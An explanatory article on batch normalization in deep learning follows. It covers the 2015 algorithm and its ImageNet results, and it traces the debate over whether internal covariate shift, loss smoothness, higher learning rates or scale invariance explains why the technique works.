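# Batch normalization and the debate over why it works

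## How batch normalization works and what it achieved in 2015

Batch normalization is a technique for training deep neural networks. For each small group of training examples, it rescales each number inside the network to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the group, then applies a scale and a shift that the network learns along with its other parameters. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced the technique at Google in *Batch Normalization*. It helped a large image classifier reach its usual accuracy in less than a tenth of the training steps. Within a year it had become one of the most common components in deep learning, and it remains standard in convolutional networks, according to IEEE's *Batch normalization*. In 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning gave Ioffe and Szegedy its Test of Time Award.

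Researchers largely agree that batch normalization works but disagree about why. Its inventors credited a reduction in "internal covariate shift", their name for the way a layer's inputs drift as earlier layers train. Other researchers have since challenged that explanation and proposed others, most of which start from some feature of the technique's short calculation.

### Why deep networks were hard to train

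A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers $u$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a list of biases $b$, and applies a simple nonlinear function $g$ to each result, so its output is $g(Wu + b)$. That output becomes the input of the next layer. The numbers the network computes along the way for a given input are called its activations.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. The usual method is gradient descent, which computes how fast the loss would change as each weight changes (the gradient), then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate scales these moves. Training is slow if the learning rate is too low, but if it is too high, the weights overshoot and the loss can grow without bound. Computing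 the gradient over a million images before every update would take too long, so each training step uses only a minibatch, a small group of examples (32 images in the main experiment of 2015).

A good learning rate is harder to find in a deeper network. Backpropagation computes the gradient from the output back to the input, multiplying by some factor at each layer. If every layer rescales the signal by a factor $c$, then $L$ layers rescale it by $c^L$, as He, Zhang and colleagues observed in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). Over 20 layers, a factor of 0.5 shrinks a gradient about a million-fold, and a factor of 1.5 enlarges it more than 3,000-fold. The early layers barely learn when gradients vanish, and training breaks down when they explode.

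The sigmoid, $g(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, was long a common nonlinear function, and it made the problem worse. Its slope never exceeds 1/4, and the curve is almost flat far from zero, with a slope under 0.007 at $x = 5$. Engineers call a unit in this flat region saturated, and almost no gradient passes back through it. A change in the weights of earlier layers can saturate many units at once. The usual remedy was the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(x, 0)$, whose slope is 1 for every positive input.

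Even with ReLU, a deep network could fail to train because of its starting weights. He and colleagues reported that networks with more than eight convolutional layers had trouble converging when the initial weights were drawn from a distribution with a fixed standard deviation. For one network with ten such layers, they calculated that the usual standard deviation of 0.01 made the gradient near the input about 17,000 times smaller than it should have been. Some practitioners avoided the problem by training a shallower network first and reusing its weights, and others attached extra classifiers to the middle layers. He and colleagues instead set the standard deviation for each layer according to its size, using $\sqrt{2/n}$ for a unit with $n$ inputs. This allowed them to train a 30-layer network that had stalled under an earlier scheme. Initialization, however, sets the scale of the activations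 only at the start. According to *Normalization Layers*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, nothing keeps those scales aligned once the weights begin to change.

### The algorithm

Researchers had long known that networks train faster on whitened inputs, which are shifted and scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 and have the correlations between them removed. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the same benefit at every layer, but full whitening took too much computation because it requires the covariance of every pair of activations. So they normalized each activation separately, without removing the correlations. They also computed the mean and variance from the current minibatch, because recomputing them over the whole training set after every update was impractical.

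Take one activation, with values $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ across the $m$ examples of a minibatch. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the minibatch mean: $\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i$
2. Compute the minibatch variance: $\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (x_i - \mu)^2$
3. Normalize: $\hat{x}_i = \dfrac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$
4. Scale and shift: $y_i = \gamma \hat{x}_i + \beta$

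The constant $\epsilon$, typically 0.00001, prevents division by zero when all the values are equal. During training, gradient descent adjusts the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ along with the weights.

Suppose the minibatch has four examples and the activation takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5 and the variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. Subtracting 5 and dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ gives about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the layer outputs −1.68, 0.11, 1.89 and 3.68. The values 20, 40, 60 and 80 would produce the same output, as would 102, 104, 106 and 108, because step 3 removes both the scale and the offset of the input.

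Step 4 can reverse step 3. If $\gamma = \sqrt{5}$ and $\beta = 5$, the example returns to 2, 4, 6 and 8. Ioffe and Szegedy included the two parameters because normalization alone would restrict what a layer can represent. For instance, a sigmoid whose inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 operates mostly on the nearly straight part of its curve. With $\gamma$ and $\beta$, the network can still produce any range of values it could before, but the two parameters now control that range directly, whereas it previously depended on all the weights of the earlier layers.

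In the original design, batch normalization sits between the matrix multiplication and the nonlinear function, so that $g(Wu + b)$ becomes $g(\mathrm{BN}(Wu))$. The bias $b$ is unnecessary because subtracting the mean would cancel it, and $\beta$ does the same job. Ioffe and Szegedy chose this position because they expected $Wu$ to have a more symmetric, bell-shaped distribution than the output of a nonlinear function, so fixing its mean and variance would come closer to fixing the whole distribution.

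### Gradients through the mean and variance

The mean and variance in steps 1 and 2 depend on the activations, which depend on the weights, so backpropagation has to take this dependence into account. Ioffe and Szegedy showed why with a layer that adds a learned bias $b$ to its input and then subtracts the mean of the result. If gradient descent treats the mean as a constant, it changes $b$ by some amount $\Delta b$ to lower the loss. But the mean also changes by $\Delta b$, so the subtraction cancels the update, and the layer's output and the loss stay the same. The next step pushes $b$ the same way again, and $b$ grows without limit while the loss doesn't improve. In their first experiments, Ioffe and Szegedy computed the normalization statistics outside the gradient step, and the model blew up.

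The remedy is to differentiate through all four steps. Write $d_i$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the normalized value $\hat{x}_i$, and a bar for an average over the minibatch. The chain-rule formulas in the 2015 paper then simplify to

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\left(d_i - \bar{d} - \hat{x}_i\,\overline{d\hat{x}}\right)$$

Subtracting $\bar{d}$ removes the part of the gradient that would move all the activations up or down together. The last term removes the part that would stretch them away from their mean. Normalization would undo both changes, so making them would have no effect. The gradient for a bias added before the normalization is the sum of this expression over the minibatch, which is zero. The bias that kept growing in the example therefore stays at its initial value.

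### Convolutional layers

Image networks consist mainly of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel, or feature map. To normalize all positions in the same way, batch normalization computes one mean and one variance per channel, over all positions and all examples in the minibatch. If a channel has $p \times q$ positions and the minibatch has $m$ examples, the statistics come from $m \cdot p \cdot q$ values. Each channel also has a single $\gamma$ and a single $\beta$.

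Pooling across positions makes the estimates much steadier. *Normalization Layers* gives the example of LeNet, a small classic image network, with a minibatch of 128. Each channel of its first layer has 28 × 28 positions, so each mean averages 100,352 values. In a fully connected layer, where each output has its own weight for each input, each mean would average only 128.

### One example's output depends on the others

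Replacing the last example in the earlier minibatch 2, 4, 6, 8 with one whose activation is 20 raises the mean to 8 and the variance to 50. The third example's activation is still 6, but its normalized value falls from 0.45 to −0.28. If a ReLU came next (with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$), it would output a positive number in the first case and zero in the second. In a fully connected layer with a minibatch of one, the single value equals its own mean, so the layer outputs $\beta$ whatever the input.

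This coupling between examples is unusual, because most operations in a neural network process each example separately. Ioffe and Szegedy considered it an advantage. Random shuffling groups an image with different images each time it appears, which adds some noise to its activations, and they found that this noise helped the network do well on images it had not trained on.

The same coupling can also do harm. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, trained an image classifier on groups of 32 images that always contained two images from each of 16 classes. The network learned to use information about the other image of the same class, which leaked through the shared mean and variance, so it predicted well on groups built this way and poorly on random ones. Small groups can raise the error rate even without such a pattern. Wu and Johnson trained two copies of a standard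 50-layer network with a total batch of 256 images, computing the normalization statistics over 32 images at a time in one copy and over 2 in the other. The error rates were 23.5% and 32.0%, respectively, even with carefully computed statistics at test time.

### Training and inference

A trained network often has to classify one image at a time, and its answer should not depend on which other images arrive with it. At inference, when the trained network is in use, batch normalization therefore replaces minibatch statistics with fixed estimates of the mean and variance over the training data, which Ioffe and Szegedy called population statistics. If the stored mean and variance in the running example are both 5, an activation of 6 always becomes 0.45. With fixed statistics, the four steps reduce to multiplying by one constant and adding another. Engineers can fold both constants into the weights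 of the previous layer, so that normalization adds no computation at inference.

Ioffe and Szegedy computed the population statistics after training, by averaging over many minibatches with the weights held fixed. They also mentioned using moving averages, updated at every training step, to track accuracy during training, and software libraries adopted these as the default. A moving average lags behind a network that is changing quickly. In a run with very large batches, Wu and Johnson measured an error rate of 52.8% with moving averages after 30 passes through the data, compared with 39.4% for the same weights with freshly computed statistics. By the end of training, the two error rates were nearly equal, at 24.0% and 23.7%.

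### The ImageNet experiment

Ioffe and Szegedy tested the technique on ImageNet, a benchmark in which a network assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 classes. Their baseline was a variant of Inception, then Google's image network, with 13.6 million parameters and ReLU as its nonlinear function. They measured accuracy as the share of validation images (held out from training) that the network classified correctly on its first guess, using a single crop of each image. Inception peaked at 72.2% after 31.0 million training steps. They then counted the steps each normalized version needed to reach that accuracy.

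| Network | Initial learning rate | Steps to 72.2% | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| BN-Baseline (batch normalization only) | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| BN-x5 (with seven further changes) | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| BN-x30 (as BN-x5, higher learning rate) | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the result as the same accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps, and this is the figure that later accounts usually repeat. It compares Inception with BN-x5. Between those two networks, Ioffe and Szegedy did more than add batch normalization:

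- They raised the initial learning rate five-fold.
- They removed dropout, a method that switches off random activations during training to reduce overfitting.
- They cut the penalty on large weights (L2 regularization) by a factor of 5.
- They made the learning rate decay six times faster over the course of training.
- They removed local response normalization, an older operation that rescales activations relative to their neighbors.
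- They shuffled the training images more thoroughly, so that the same images did not always share a minibatch. This alone added about 1% to validation accuracy.
- They applied weaker photometric distortions (random changes to the lighting and color of the training images), since a faster network sees each image fewer times.

Batch normalization alone cut the number of training steps from 31.0 million to 13.3 million, a factor of 2.3. The seven further changes cut it to 2.1 million, another factor of 6.3.

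Normalization deserves credit for more than the 2.3-fold gain. When Ioffe and Szegedy tried the five-fold increase in learning rate on the original Inception, its parameters grew until they overflowed the computer's number format, so what seems the most important of the seven changes was possible only with normalization. The other changes may not have depended on it. Better shuffling and weaker distortions are possible in any network, but the paper reports no run of plain Inception with either, and no runs that separate the effects of the seven changes. The 14-fold figure is best read as the combined gain from batch normalization and a retuned training recipe, an unknown part of which only normalization made possible. The ratio might also have been different with a target lower than 72.2%, which Inception reached only at its peak.

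Both figures count steps, but each step takes somewhat more computation with normalization. Training times from Ioffe's award talk allow a rough check. According to *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a blogger's notes on the talk, training Inception on ordinary processors took about a month. Batch normalization cut this to 15 days, and higher learning rates then cut it to three. The time fell by a factor of about 2 and then 5, roughly the same split as in the step counts.

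An independent test a year later also suggests that the retuning matters. Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, added batch normalization to two networks and changed nothing else. They used smaller images and compared final accuracy, so their results do not measure training speed. CaffeNet's accuracy rose from 47.1% to 47.8% with normalization before the nonlinear function, and to 49.9% with normalization after it. The accuracy of GoogLeNet, the original version of Inception, fell from 61.9% to 60.3% and 59.6% respectively. Mishkin and colleagues noted that Ioffe and Szegedy had also reduced regularization, altered the learning-rate schedule and reshuffled the data.

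### Learning rates, sigmoids and the accuracy record

BN-x30 started more slowly than BN-x5 but reached a higher accuracy, 74.8% after 6 million steps. Inception needed about five times as many steps to reach 72.2%. *ImageNet pre-trained models with batch normalization* (2016) reports the same pattern in AlexNet and VGG19. With normalization, higher learning rates gave slower progress at first but a lower final error.

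A small experiment in *Normalization Layers* shows how much batch normalization can widen the range of workable learning rates. It trains LeNet, with sigmoids, on small pictures of clothing at learning rates from 0.03 to 10. Without normalization, the network did well only between about 1 and 3. With normalization, it reached roughly 85% accuracy or better at every rate tested, a 300-fold range. Normalization adds only 226 parameters to the original 61,706, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain the improvement.

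Ioffe and Szegedy also replaced every ReLU in BN-x5 with a sigmoid, which practitioners had largely abandoned for deep networks. The normalized network reached 69.8% accuracy, only a few points below its ReLU counterpart. Without normalization, Inception with sigmoids never exceeded chance accuracy of one in a thousand. Mishkin and colleagues saw the same thing on CaffeNet, where the loss of a plain sigmoid network never decreased, while a sigmoid network with batch normalization beat a ReLU network without it.

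Ioffe and Szegedy also averaged the predictions of six networks based on BN-x30. On the ImageNet test set, the correct class was missing from the ensemble's five best guesses for 4.82% of images, compared with an estimated 5.1% for human raters. The previous record was 4.94%, which He and colleagues had achieved without batch normalization, using careful initialization and a modified ReLU. The new record drew attention to batch normalization, but the step counts and the sigmoid result are much better evidence of what it does.

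## The internal covariate shift explanation and the 2018 challenge to it

### The case for internal covariate shift

Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation predicted the success with sigmoids. They defined internal covariate shift as the change in the distribution of a network's activations caused by changes in its parameters during training. They adapted the name from covariate shift, a statistical term for a change in the distribution of a learning system's inputs, as when a model trained on daylight photographs has to classify photographs taken at night. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that the layers of a network face the same problem throughout training.

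To make the argument, they split a network in two. The first part, with parameters $\Theta_1$, turns the input $u$ into activations $x = F_1(u, \Theta_1)$. The second part, with parameters $\Theta_2$, turns those activations into the loss, $\ell = F_2(x, \Theta_2)$. Write $\nabla_{\Theta_2}$ for the gradient with respect to $\Theta_2$ and a bar, as before, for an average over the minibatch. With learning rate $\alpha$, each training step changes the second part by

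$$\Delta\Theta_2 = -\alpha\,\overline{\nabla_{\Theta_2} F_2(x, \Theta_2)}$$

The first part of the network affects this formula only through $x$. The update is the same one a stand-alone network $F_2$ would make if $x$ were its training data, so anything that helps a stand-alone network train, such as a fixed input distribution, should help $F_2$ too. But $\Theta_1$ changes at every training step, so the distribution of $x$ changes too, and $\Theta_2$ has to keep readjusting. The network can be split between any two layers, so the argument applies to every layer after the first.

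In networks with sigmoid activations, this drift in layer inputs can slow training, because updates to the lower layers can saturate many units at once, especially in deeper networks. If the inputs stayed in a stable range, fewer units would saturate and training would speed up.

Ioffe and Szegedy tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained two networks with three hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units each, one with batch normalization in every hidden layer and one without. Each network trained for 50,000 steps, with 60 images per minibatch. For one typical unit in the last hidden layer, they plotted the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of the sigmoid's input during training. The percentiles moved considerably in the network without batch normalization and much less in the normalized one, which also reached a higher test accuracy.

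The drift in small unnormalized networks seems to be real. *Neural sampling machine with stochastic synapse allows brain-like learning and inference* reports the same three percentiles for a conventional network, and they also change significantly during learning. The MNIST experiment is weaker evidence that the drift matters. Batch normalization fixes the mean and variance of each sigmoid's input, apart from the learned scale and shift, so it was almost certain to make the distribution steadier. Accuracy and stability improved together, but the experiment did not change either one separately.

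### Rahimi's complaint and Lipton and Steinhardt's criticism

For two years, few researchers publicly questioned the internal covariate shift explanation. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi used an award talk at NIPS, the field's largest conference, to complain that machine learning had become "alchemy", with batch normalization as one of his examples. In a passage reproduced in University of Toronto lecture slides, he said he was content to use techniques he didn't understand, just as he was content to fly in an airplane, but thought it better to build on things that people understand deeply. He asked his audience, "Don't you want to see evidence that Batch Norm reduces internal covariate shift?" He also asked why reducing it would speed up gradient descent.

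The deep learning researcher Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the charge of alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before the theory that explains it. This defends the use of batch normalization but does not answer Rahimi's two questions about internal covariate shift.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, made the complaint more specific. They used internal covariate shift as their first example of speculation that readers mistake for explanation. Ioffe and Szegedy had written that batch normalization reduces changes in the distribution of activations, but there are many ways to measure the difference between two distributions, and they had not chosen one. Without a measure, the statement is too vague to be true or false. Other researchers nevertheless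 repeated it as fact. Lipton and Steinhardt quote a 2015 paper by Noh, Hong and Han in which the difficulty of training deep networks "due to the internal-covariate-shift problem" is "well-known". (They also list examples of the same fault in their own work.)

Their second objection concerns the term "covariate shift", which comes from statistics. There it means that the distribution of inputs changes while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Inside a network, the correct answer usually changes too. Suppose an update to the earlier layers reverses the sign of one activation. Its normalized values still have the mean of 0 and variance of 1 that batch normalization sets, but every later weight that uses this activation now has the wrong sign. The stand-alone network in Ioffe and Szegedy's argument would face new labels as well as new inputs, and normalizing the inputs doesn't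 correct for the new labels.

### The first test: adding shift after normalization

Santurkar, Tsipras and two colleagues at MIT ran the experiments that Rahimi had asked for and reported them in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained VGG, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. They used minibatches of 128 images, a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and 15,000 training steps. Without data augmentation (random changes to the training images), the network reached 83% test accuracy with batch normalization and 80% without it. With augmentation, it reached 92% and 88%. The normalized network also trained much faster, but in plots of the inputs to sample layers over time, the distributions looked only marginally more stable than in the plain network.

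They then made the distributions unstable on purpose. After each normalization, they multiplied every activation by a random scale between 1 and 1.25 and added a random shift between −0.5 and 0.5. They drew a new scale and shift for each unit at every training step, and varied both slightly from example to example. A normalized activation has a standard deviation of 1 before the learned scale, so its mean could jump by as much as a full standard deviation from one step to the next. The resulting distributions were less stable than those of the network without normalization. Even so, the noisy network trained almost as fast as the ordinary normalized one, and much faster than the unnormalized one.

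This is strong evidence against the claim that a layer needs inputs with a steady mean and variance to train quickly. It is weaker evidence that shift is harmless, because the next normalization layer cancels much of the noise. A shift that is the same for every example adds a constant to the next layer's $Wu$, and subtracting the minibatch mean removes that constant, just as the values 102, 104, 106 and 108 gave the same output as 2, 4, 6 and 8. A scale factor common to all units would also cancel. Some noise still gets through because the scales differ between units, each example has its own small variation, and the nonlinear function sits between the noise and the next normalization, so a shift changes which values a ReLU sets to zero. But no layer passes on all of the noise, and it can't build up with depth.

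A plain network has no such protection, and when Santurkar and colleagues added the same noise to one, it did not train at all. They mention this result to show how large the noise was. A defender of the 2015 explanation could also cite it, since it is what we would expect if shift is harmful and normalization limits the harm. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the noise had a fixed size and so was proportionally larger wherever the plain network's activations were small.

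The noise also differed from the drift that Ioffe and Szegedy described. It was random and had the same average at every step, so a layer could learn weights that worked well across the whole range of noise. Drift caused by training can keep moving in one direction, and a layer would have to keep adjusting to it.

### The second test: redefining shift by its effect on gradients

Santurkar and colleagues next asked whether some broader notion of internal covariate shift might still explain the benefit. Ioffe and Szegedy had worried that each layer must readjust when the layers before it change. The gradient determines how a layer adjusts, so the new definition measures how much a layer's gradient changes once the earlier layers have moved. For layer $i$ of $k$ at training step $t$, they computed two gradients on the same minibatch:

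$$G_i = \nabla_{W_i}\mathcal{L}\left(W_1^{(t)}, \ldots, W_k^{(t)}\right)$$

$$G_i' = \nabla_{W_i}\mathcal{L}\left(W_1^{(t+1)}, \ldots, W_{i-1}^{(t+1)}, W_i^{(t)}, \ldots, W_k^{(t)}\right)$$

Santurkar and colleagues compared two gradients for each layer $i$. The first, $G_i$, is the gradient that training uses, with every layer at its current weights. The second, $G_i'$, is the gradient after all the earlier layers have taken their step. They defined internal covariate shift as the distance $\|G_i - G_i'\|$, and they also recorded the angle between the two gradients, which does not depend on their size.

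If batch normalization reduced this kind of shift, the two gradients would be closer together in normalized networks. In VGG, the shift was about the same with normalization as without it, and sometimes larger. The clearest result came from a deep linear network with 25 layers, each a 10 × 10 matrix. The product of these matrices had to match a random target matrix on 1,000 random inputs. Every update used all 1,000 inputs, so there was no minibatch noise. The plain network showed almost no shift throughout training. The normalized network reached a far lower loss, even though its $G_i$ and $G_i'$ were almost uncorrelated.

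The new definition, based on the gradient, is open to dispute. Ioffe and Szegedy wrote about distributions of activations, and a distribution can stay fixed while the gradient changes, as in the reversed-sign example. But the only harm they attributed to drift in a network without saturating units was the need to readjust, and the gradient is a reasonable measure of that. Anyone who rejects the new definition still needs to offer another that can be measured and that predicts training speed.

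A more practical objection is that the measure depends on how far the earlier layers move in one step. The learning rate for the linear networks was 0.000001. If the plain network's weights hardly moved at that rate, its gradients would hardly change either, however much its layers depended on each other. A network that learns faster changes more per step and can show more "shift" for that reason alone. The result refutes the simple prediction that normalization makes layers more independent of each other, but the linear-network comparison may exaggerate the difference.

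The 2015 explanation was strongest for networks with sigmoids, which can saturate, but neither test used such a network. VGG uses ReLU, and the linear network has no nonlinear function. Drift into the sigmoid's flat regions may well have hurt the MNIST network and yet explain little of the gains in networks with ReLU.

### A smoother loss

In place of internal covariate shift, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss smoother as a function of the weights. They used two standard notions. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, so a small $L$ rules out steep slopes. It is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, so a small $\beta$ rules out sharp bends. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the learned shift of the same name.)

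The second property limits the learning rate. If the loss is $\beta$-smooth, a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ from weights $w$ with gradient $g$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}(w - \eta g) \le \mathcal{L}(w) - \eta\left(1 - \frac{\eta\beta}{2}\right)\|g\|^2$$

The loss is certain to fall as long as $\eta$ is below $2/\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the range of safe learning rates. This would explain why normalized networks can be trained at higher rates, which gave Ioffe and Szegedy much of their speedup on ImageNet. The loss of a ReLU network has kinks, so no single $\beta$ holds everywhere. Santurkar and colleagues therefore measured an "effective" value near the training path.

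At points throughout training, they computed the gradient and moved the weights along it by different amounts, from half the usual step to four times that step for VGG. These were only probes, and training continued from the original weights. They recorded three things:

- **The loss at each point.** In the plain network it varied over a very wide range, especially early in training. In the normalized network the range was much narrower.
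- **The distance between the starting gradient and the gradient at each point.** Santurkar and colleagues call this gradient predictiveness. Early in training, the distance was almost a hundred times smaller with normalization.
- **The largest change in the gradient per unit of distance moved**, which is the effective $\beta$. This was also consistently lower with normalization.

They found a similar pattern in the deep linear network, and in VGG the loss behaved much the same along random directions.

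The hundredfold difference is measured as an absolute distance, so a network with smaller gradients would score better even if their direction were no more reliable. The measurements are also hard to reconcile with the second test, in which a layer's gradient changed as much or more in the normalized network. The two findings can both be true, because the second test moved only the earlier layers and did not divide the change in gradient by the distance they moved. But if the loss were smoother in every direction, the gradient should change less in both cases, unless the normalized network was taking longer steps.

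Santurkar and colleagues then tried three other ways of normalizing. Each subtracts the mean, as batch normalization does, but replaces the standard deviation with the average $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm of the activations, computed before the subtraction. (The $\ell_1$ norm adds up absolute values, the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value.) With these methods, the distributions shifted more than in a plain network. All three still trained VGG about as well as batch normalization, and the $\ell_1$ version outperformed it on the linear network. All three also made the loss smoother.

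This result is stronger evidence against the 2015 explanation than the noise experiment, because it involves no injected noise that a later layer could cancel. It is weaker evidence for smoothness, because the three alternatives share other properties with batch normalization, such as removing any common scale from a layer's output, and any of these could be the cause. No experiment in the paper changes smoothness while holding these other properties fixed. Peng, Yu and Yu (2024), in *Re-Thinking the Effectiveness of Batch Normalization and Beyond*, are among those who have since questioned whether smoothness is a sufficient explanation.

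### The theorem

Santurkar and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument. They compared a network with a copy that has one batch normalization layer added after one fully connected layer. Take a single output of that layer, with values $y_1, \ldots, y_m$ across the minibatch, standard deviation $\sigma$ and normalized values $\hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_m$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the $m$ values in the original network, and $\hat{g}$ the same gradient in the copy. Their first theorem states that

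$$\|\hat{g}\|^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\|g\|^2 - \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_{i} g_i\Big)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_{i} g_i\hat{y}_i\Big)^2\right)$$

Normalization removes the same two parts of the gradient as in backpropagation, the part that shifts all the activations together and the part that stretches them, because it would undo both changes anyway. It then multiplies the square of the remaining gradient by $\gamma^2/\sigma^2$. A smaller gradient means that the loss changes more slowly as the activations move.

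The proof uses the gradient formula for batch normalization to compute the gradient's squared length. In the earlier minibatch of 2, 4, 6 and 8, if $g = (3, 1, 0, 0)$, then $\|g\|^2 = 10$. The first subtracted term is $4^2/4 = 4$ and the second is 5, which leaves 1. If $\gamma = \sigma$, the length of the gradient falls from about 3.2 to 1.

The theorem explains more when the two subtracted terms are larger. If $\gamma = \sigma$, the loss becomes flat in the directions of those two terms and stays as steep as before in the other $m - 2$ directions, or 126 for a minibatch of 128. Santurkar and colleagues expect the subtracted terms to be large in practice because a gradient is usually correlated with the activation, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

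Santurkar and colleagues point out that $\sigma$ tends to be large in practice, so the factor $\gamma^2/\sigma^2$ would shrink the gradient further. But they treat $\gamma$ as a constant, whereas training adjusts it, and the factor enlarges the gradient when $\gamma$ exceeds $\sigma$. The proof also assumes that the gradient arriving from the later layers is the same in both networks. This is guaranteed only when the added layer outputs the original values, with $\gamma = \sigma$ and a learned shift equal to the mean, and in that case the factor is 1.

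Further theorems extend the result to curvature and to the weights. The curvature theorem requires extra conditions, such as a loss that is locally convex in the activations. The theorem for the weights compares worst cases over all inputs up to a given size, so it doesn't imply that the gradient is smaller on the network's actual inputs. All of these results concern adding one normalization layer. Real networks have many, and their factors of $\gamma/\sigma$ multiply during backpropagation, so a modest effect at each layer could become very large in either direction. The theorems show that normalization can smooth the loss, but the evidence that it does so in deep networks comes from the measurements.

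### Revisions and Ioffe's retrospective

Some researchers kept the original idea and tried to make it precise. Huang and Yu (2020), in *An Internal Covariate Shift Bounding Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the kind of measure that Lipton and Steinhardt had found missing. They used the Earth Mover distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another if probability were a pile of earth. They still thought the shift was worth reducing, and they designed a method called unitizing to keep it within bounds. But they conceded much of the criticism, writing that batch normalization's ability to reduce the shift was unknown and that it controls only the mean and variance, which they considered a weak constraint on a distribution.

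The older explanation still appears in applied work, often alongside the newer one. *A systematic benchmarking of deep transfer learning architectures and optimization strategies*, a paper on detecting COVID-19 in lung ultrasound images, lists both a smoother objective and a reduced "internal covariance shift" among the advantages of batch normalization.

When Ioffe and Szegedy received the Test of Time Award on July 16, 2025, Ioffe gave a talk titled "Batch Normalization: the right, the wrong, and the unexpected". *BatchNorm ten years on* reports that about halfway through, he turned to later research for and against the proposed reasons why the technique works. According to an AI-written review of the session, he was honest about what the 2015 paper got wrong, namely the internal covariate shift framing, and incorporated Santurkar and colleagues' account of a smoother loss. A machine-written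 review is poor evidence for how much he conceded, although the talk's title suggests that he conceded something.

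## Other explanations and the tests that separate them

A smoother loss would help mainly by allowing larger training steps. Other researchers reached larger steps in different ways, and some doubted that step size was the main benefit.

### Larger learning rates

Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, argued that almost all of batch normalization's benefit comes from the higher learning rates it permits. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. A ResNet has residual connections, which add the input of each block of layers to the block's output. With batch normalization, the network trained at an initial learning rate of 0.1 in 165 epochs (passes through the data). Without it, training failed at 0.1 and succeeded at 0.0001, but took about 2,400 epochs and reached a lower accuracy. They also trained the normalized network at 0.0001 for that many epochs,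 and it did no better than the unnormalized one. At 0.003, its accuracy was between its results at 0.0001 and 0.1.

Bjorck and colleagues investigated why the plain network fails at high learning rates by taking a single update that made the loss explode and applying it gradually. The activations in layer 80 became orders of magnitude larger than those in layer 8. Batch normalization resets the mean and variance at every layer, so this growth can't build up with depth. Two other results fit this explanation. A plain ResNet with only 32 layers could train at a rate of 0.1, and the highest workable rate fell to 0.01 when they refreshed the normalization statistics only on every other minibatch.

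Before training, the plain network already predicted the same class for almost every image, so the gradients from different images pointed the same way and added up instead of partly canceling. In a middle layer, the gradients were almost a hundred times larger than in the normalized network. Adding a single normalization layer after the last residual block allowed learning rates up to 0.03 and raised accuracy to 90.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from full normalization. The plain network could also train at 0.01 after one epoch at 0.0001. Both results suggest that a bad starting state accounts for much of the plain network's limit on learning rates.

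Wei, Stokes and Schwab (2019) also offered theoretical support in *Mean-field Analysis of Batch Normalization*. They calculated that batch normalization lowers the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which they used to measure how sharply the loss bends. They used this result to derive a formula for the highest usable learning rate, and their experiments supported the formula.

### Scale invariance and automatic step sizes

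Multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant leaves its normalized output unchanged. Ioffe and Szegedy noticed in 2015 that larger weights therefore receive smaller gradients, which should stabilize the growth of the weights. The full argument is short. Let $w$ be the weights that feed one normalized activation. For any $c > 0$,

$$\mathcal{L}(cw) = \mathcal{L}(w)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $w$ gives $\nabla\mathcal{L}(cw) = \frac{1}{c}\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)$, so doubling the weights halves the gradient. Differentiating with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives $w \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(w) = 0$, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, each plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ makes the weights longer:

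$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = \|w_t\|^2 + \eta^2\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(w_t)\|^2$$

Only the direction of the weights, $v = w/\|w\|$, affects the network's output. The gradient at $w$ is $1/\|w\|$ times the gradient at $v$, and a step of a given length turns a long vector less than a short one, which contributes a second factor of $1/\|w\|$. The direction therefore moves as if the learning rate were

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}$$

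Doubling the weights cuts this effective rate fourfold.

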